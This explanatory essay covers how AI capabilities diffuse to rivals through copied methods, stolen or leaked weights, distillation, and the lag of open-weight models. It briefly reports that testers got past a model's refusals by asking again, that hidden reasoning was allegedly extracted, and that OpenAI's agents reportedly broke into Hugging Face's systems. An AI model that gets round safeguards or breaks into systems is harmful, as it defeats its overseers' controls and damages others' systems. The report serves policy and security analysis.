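| The whole apparatus | The means to build this model and its successors | Very little, but assembling the apparatus takes years and billions of dollars |

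### Four months from o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and had weights that anyone could download.

OpenAI had said that its model learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's answers improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek had to work out its own recipe, but it had a head start because it had already described the type of reinforcement learning it used for R1 in a February 2024 paper. It then explained R1's training in another paper, so later copiers had much less to rediscover.

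DeepSeek may also have copied the behaviour of OpenAI's models, as well as an idea, when it built R1. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking those models into revealing their hidden reasoning and using what they revealed.

Several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a breakthrough may spread quickly because rivals know it is possible and focus on repeating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. This may be because GPT-4 required a huge training run, while DeepSeek could build its reasoning model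 by applying a new training method to a model it already had.

Even a copier who immediately understands a new method needs time to use it. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Epoch also points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they still need trial and error despite other people's discoveries. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods.

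### Stolen, leaked and published weights

Someone who copies an AI system's weights does not have to train the system again. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues studied how developers could prevent such copying. They described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states. They thought protection against those states would take years of further investment.

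*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that US companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes against disloyal insiders. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security measures should protect the model's weights against most attackers, but it did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated ones.

One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief would need 28 hours to copy it at ten megabytes a second, and more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. An ordinary written answer is only a few kilobytes, so customers would not notice the limit.

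In the best-known cases so far, people with legitimate access leaked the model weights. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French developer's models. A thief working for a government would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might too, so publicly known cases provide little evidence of how well the strongest defences work.

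Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without having to steal them. The developer can't withdraw the copies that other people run, monitor their users or repair their safeguards. AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

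Running a copied model for millions of customers takes many chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its computing capacity. An attacker needs far less computing power. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

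### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation lets a copier learn from a stronger model without access to its weights. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In the original technical sense of distillation, the copier's model learns the probability the stronger model gives to every possible next word. Companies don't reveal those probabilities to customers, so copiers usually work from the text alone. They can also ask the stronger model to grade their own model's answers, clean their training data, or write out the reasoning behind a solution.

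Developers often distil their own models, and the dispute is over rivals who do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using false accounts to question Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its questions to that model within 24 hours.

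More accusations followed. The June figures in the table come from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the September figures for Alibaba come from ThePrint. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports the government's accusation, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports OpenAI's.

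| Month in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Scale claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks |
| September | Anthropic | Seven laboratories, including Alibaba's | 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July |
| September | US government agencies | Six Chinese companies | No estimate of distillation's overall role |
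| September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot | Related activity by more than 15,000 users |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to their question about the June accusation. The Chinese expert they interviewed, Tian Feng, called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Chinese officials took a similar position in July talks with American officials but said they would act on proven theft, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

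A Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, summarised in a Mediafax article, gives some independent evidence that training one model on another's answers is common. In one case, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, and described this in a 2024 paper. The documents don't prove the specific accusations against companies, and nobody has published the account records or server logs behind the latest claim, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers.

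### How much distillation helps

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. His team's Olmo 3 model used 20 billion at the stage of training where such exchanges are most useful. He thinks the full amount Anthropic reported could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's small share would have made a negligible difference.

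DeepSeek's published experiments with its own model, R1, give a better idea of what a model can learn from another model's answers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows their scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
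| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on both tests, but the smallest scored less than half as much as R1. Based on this and similar evidence, Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by more in a narrow field. It doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold, which is roughly the gap in computing power between many followers and the leaders.

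CNAS considers distillation much more important. It argues that successful companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large distillation campaigns if they didn't help. That is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but not of how much, since buying answers is cheap compared with buying chips. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit properly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would need data that outsiders don't have.

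ByteDance is a rough comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. This suggests he expected distillation to help, but nobody knows how much faster ByteDance would have moved with it.

Lambert expects distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a copier can't substitute another model's attempts. Training on another model's answers can even make a model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem.

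Developers can also limit the answers that copiers collect. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, and a developer can refuse to sell its most dangerous model. But in their campaigns, copiers have mostly sought skill at programming and using software tools, and ordinary programming seems to supply most of what a model needs for hacking. A copier could therefore come much closer to a dangerous ability without collecting any answers about cyberattacks, and its model probably wouldn't have the original's safeguards.

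### What copiers can't download

The whole apparatus is much harder to copy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers and that a lack of computing power holds them back. It has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals, but Epoch, which does not compete with these companies, also considers computing power the largest factor in who can stay at the front.

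Researchers can take their knowledge with them when they change companies, but this doesn't clearly favour the followers, because leading laboratories pay more and recruit from smaller rivals and universities. Chips are even harder to obtain in secret. Lambert thinks it is far easier to get round a ban on using a model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors and set them up. A copier without these researchers and chips can keep obtaining earlier models and still be unable to build the next one first.

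### How far behind the copies are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how soon an ability becomes available to almost anyone. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's findings over time, and the table adds AISI's to them.

| Published | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch's general capabilities index, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
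| May 2026 | The same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time when both models' scores were repeatedly re-estimated from random samples of the test results. Under a stricter rule, where the open model's main score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

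The true lag may be longer. Developers of open models seem to optimize more for public tests, and their models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. Closed laboratories also withhold some of their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results.

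AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and some long simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. In 2025 AISI had found that open models lagged by six to ten months. It warns against assuming that open models will match the latest leaps in hacking as quickly, or drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. In biology, for example, many developers of narrow models publish their best version immediately, so those models have no comparable lag.

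A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, open models that are four to seven months behind the leading models can complete tasks only 36% to 55% as long.

### A few months to prepare

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to repair their systems. If open models matched Claude Mythos Preview after the interval AISI reported, a model with similar hacking skill would have become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. Open models may be taking longer. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, was six or seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.3 was already available in August, so if Epoch counted back from its release, the model matched closed models from early 2026, before Mythos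 Preview.

However, an open model can do harm without catching up. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

The same models have also become useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Defenders can use them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

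### Whether a short lag would last

Lags of a few months fit the gradualist view that rivals stay close, and they make it hard for any one developer to gain a lasting lead. But followers who depend on the leader's ideas and its models' answers may never overtake it. Epoch AI finds that every model to top its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

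These figures are weaker evidence against the threshold view because they describe models that people can use. If the decisive system is an unreleased prototype, as Yudkowsky expects, rivals can't query it and may not know it exists. Four months could also be too long if such a system acts within weeks. However, DeepSeek repeated a major advance after seeing little more than an outline and a working product.

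A short lag is a problem for supporters of narrow tools, because if one developer leaves out a dangerous ability, a less careful follower could offer it a few months later. Rules would have to cover the followers too, including those who publish their models' weights. The White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly cover only closed models so far.

Recursive self-improvement could make the lag longer if the leader gets a larger speedup than a follower would from the same level of AI, for example because it has more chips on which to run AI researchers and their experiments. If every developer gets the same speedup at a given level of ability, a follower four months behind stays four months behind, even as the difference in ability grows.

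Suppose the next stage of progress would take human researchers a year without AI. With AI doing much of the research, the leader finishes it in six months. The follower starts four months later and has so few chips that its AI makes research only 1.2 times as fast, so it needs ten months. It finishes 14 months after the leader began, and its lag has doubled from four months to eight. Falling compute needs and continued copying would tend to shorten the lag.

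The leading developer might also stop selling its best model because the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. Rivals could then no longer train on its answers, but they would keep what they had already copied. This is why CNAS worries about distillation just before AI begins to speed up its own development. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped to train itself.
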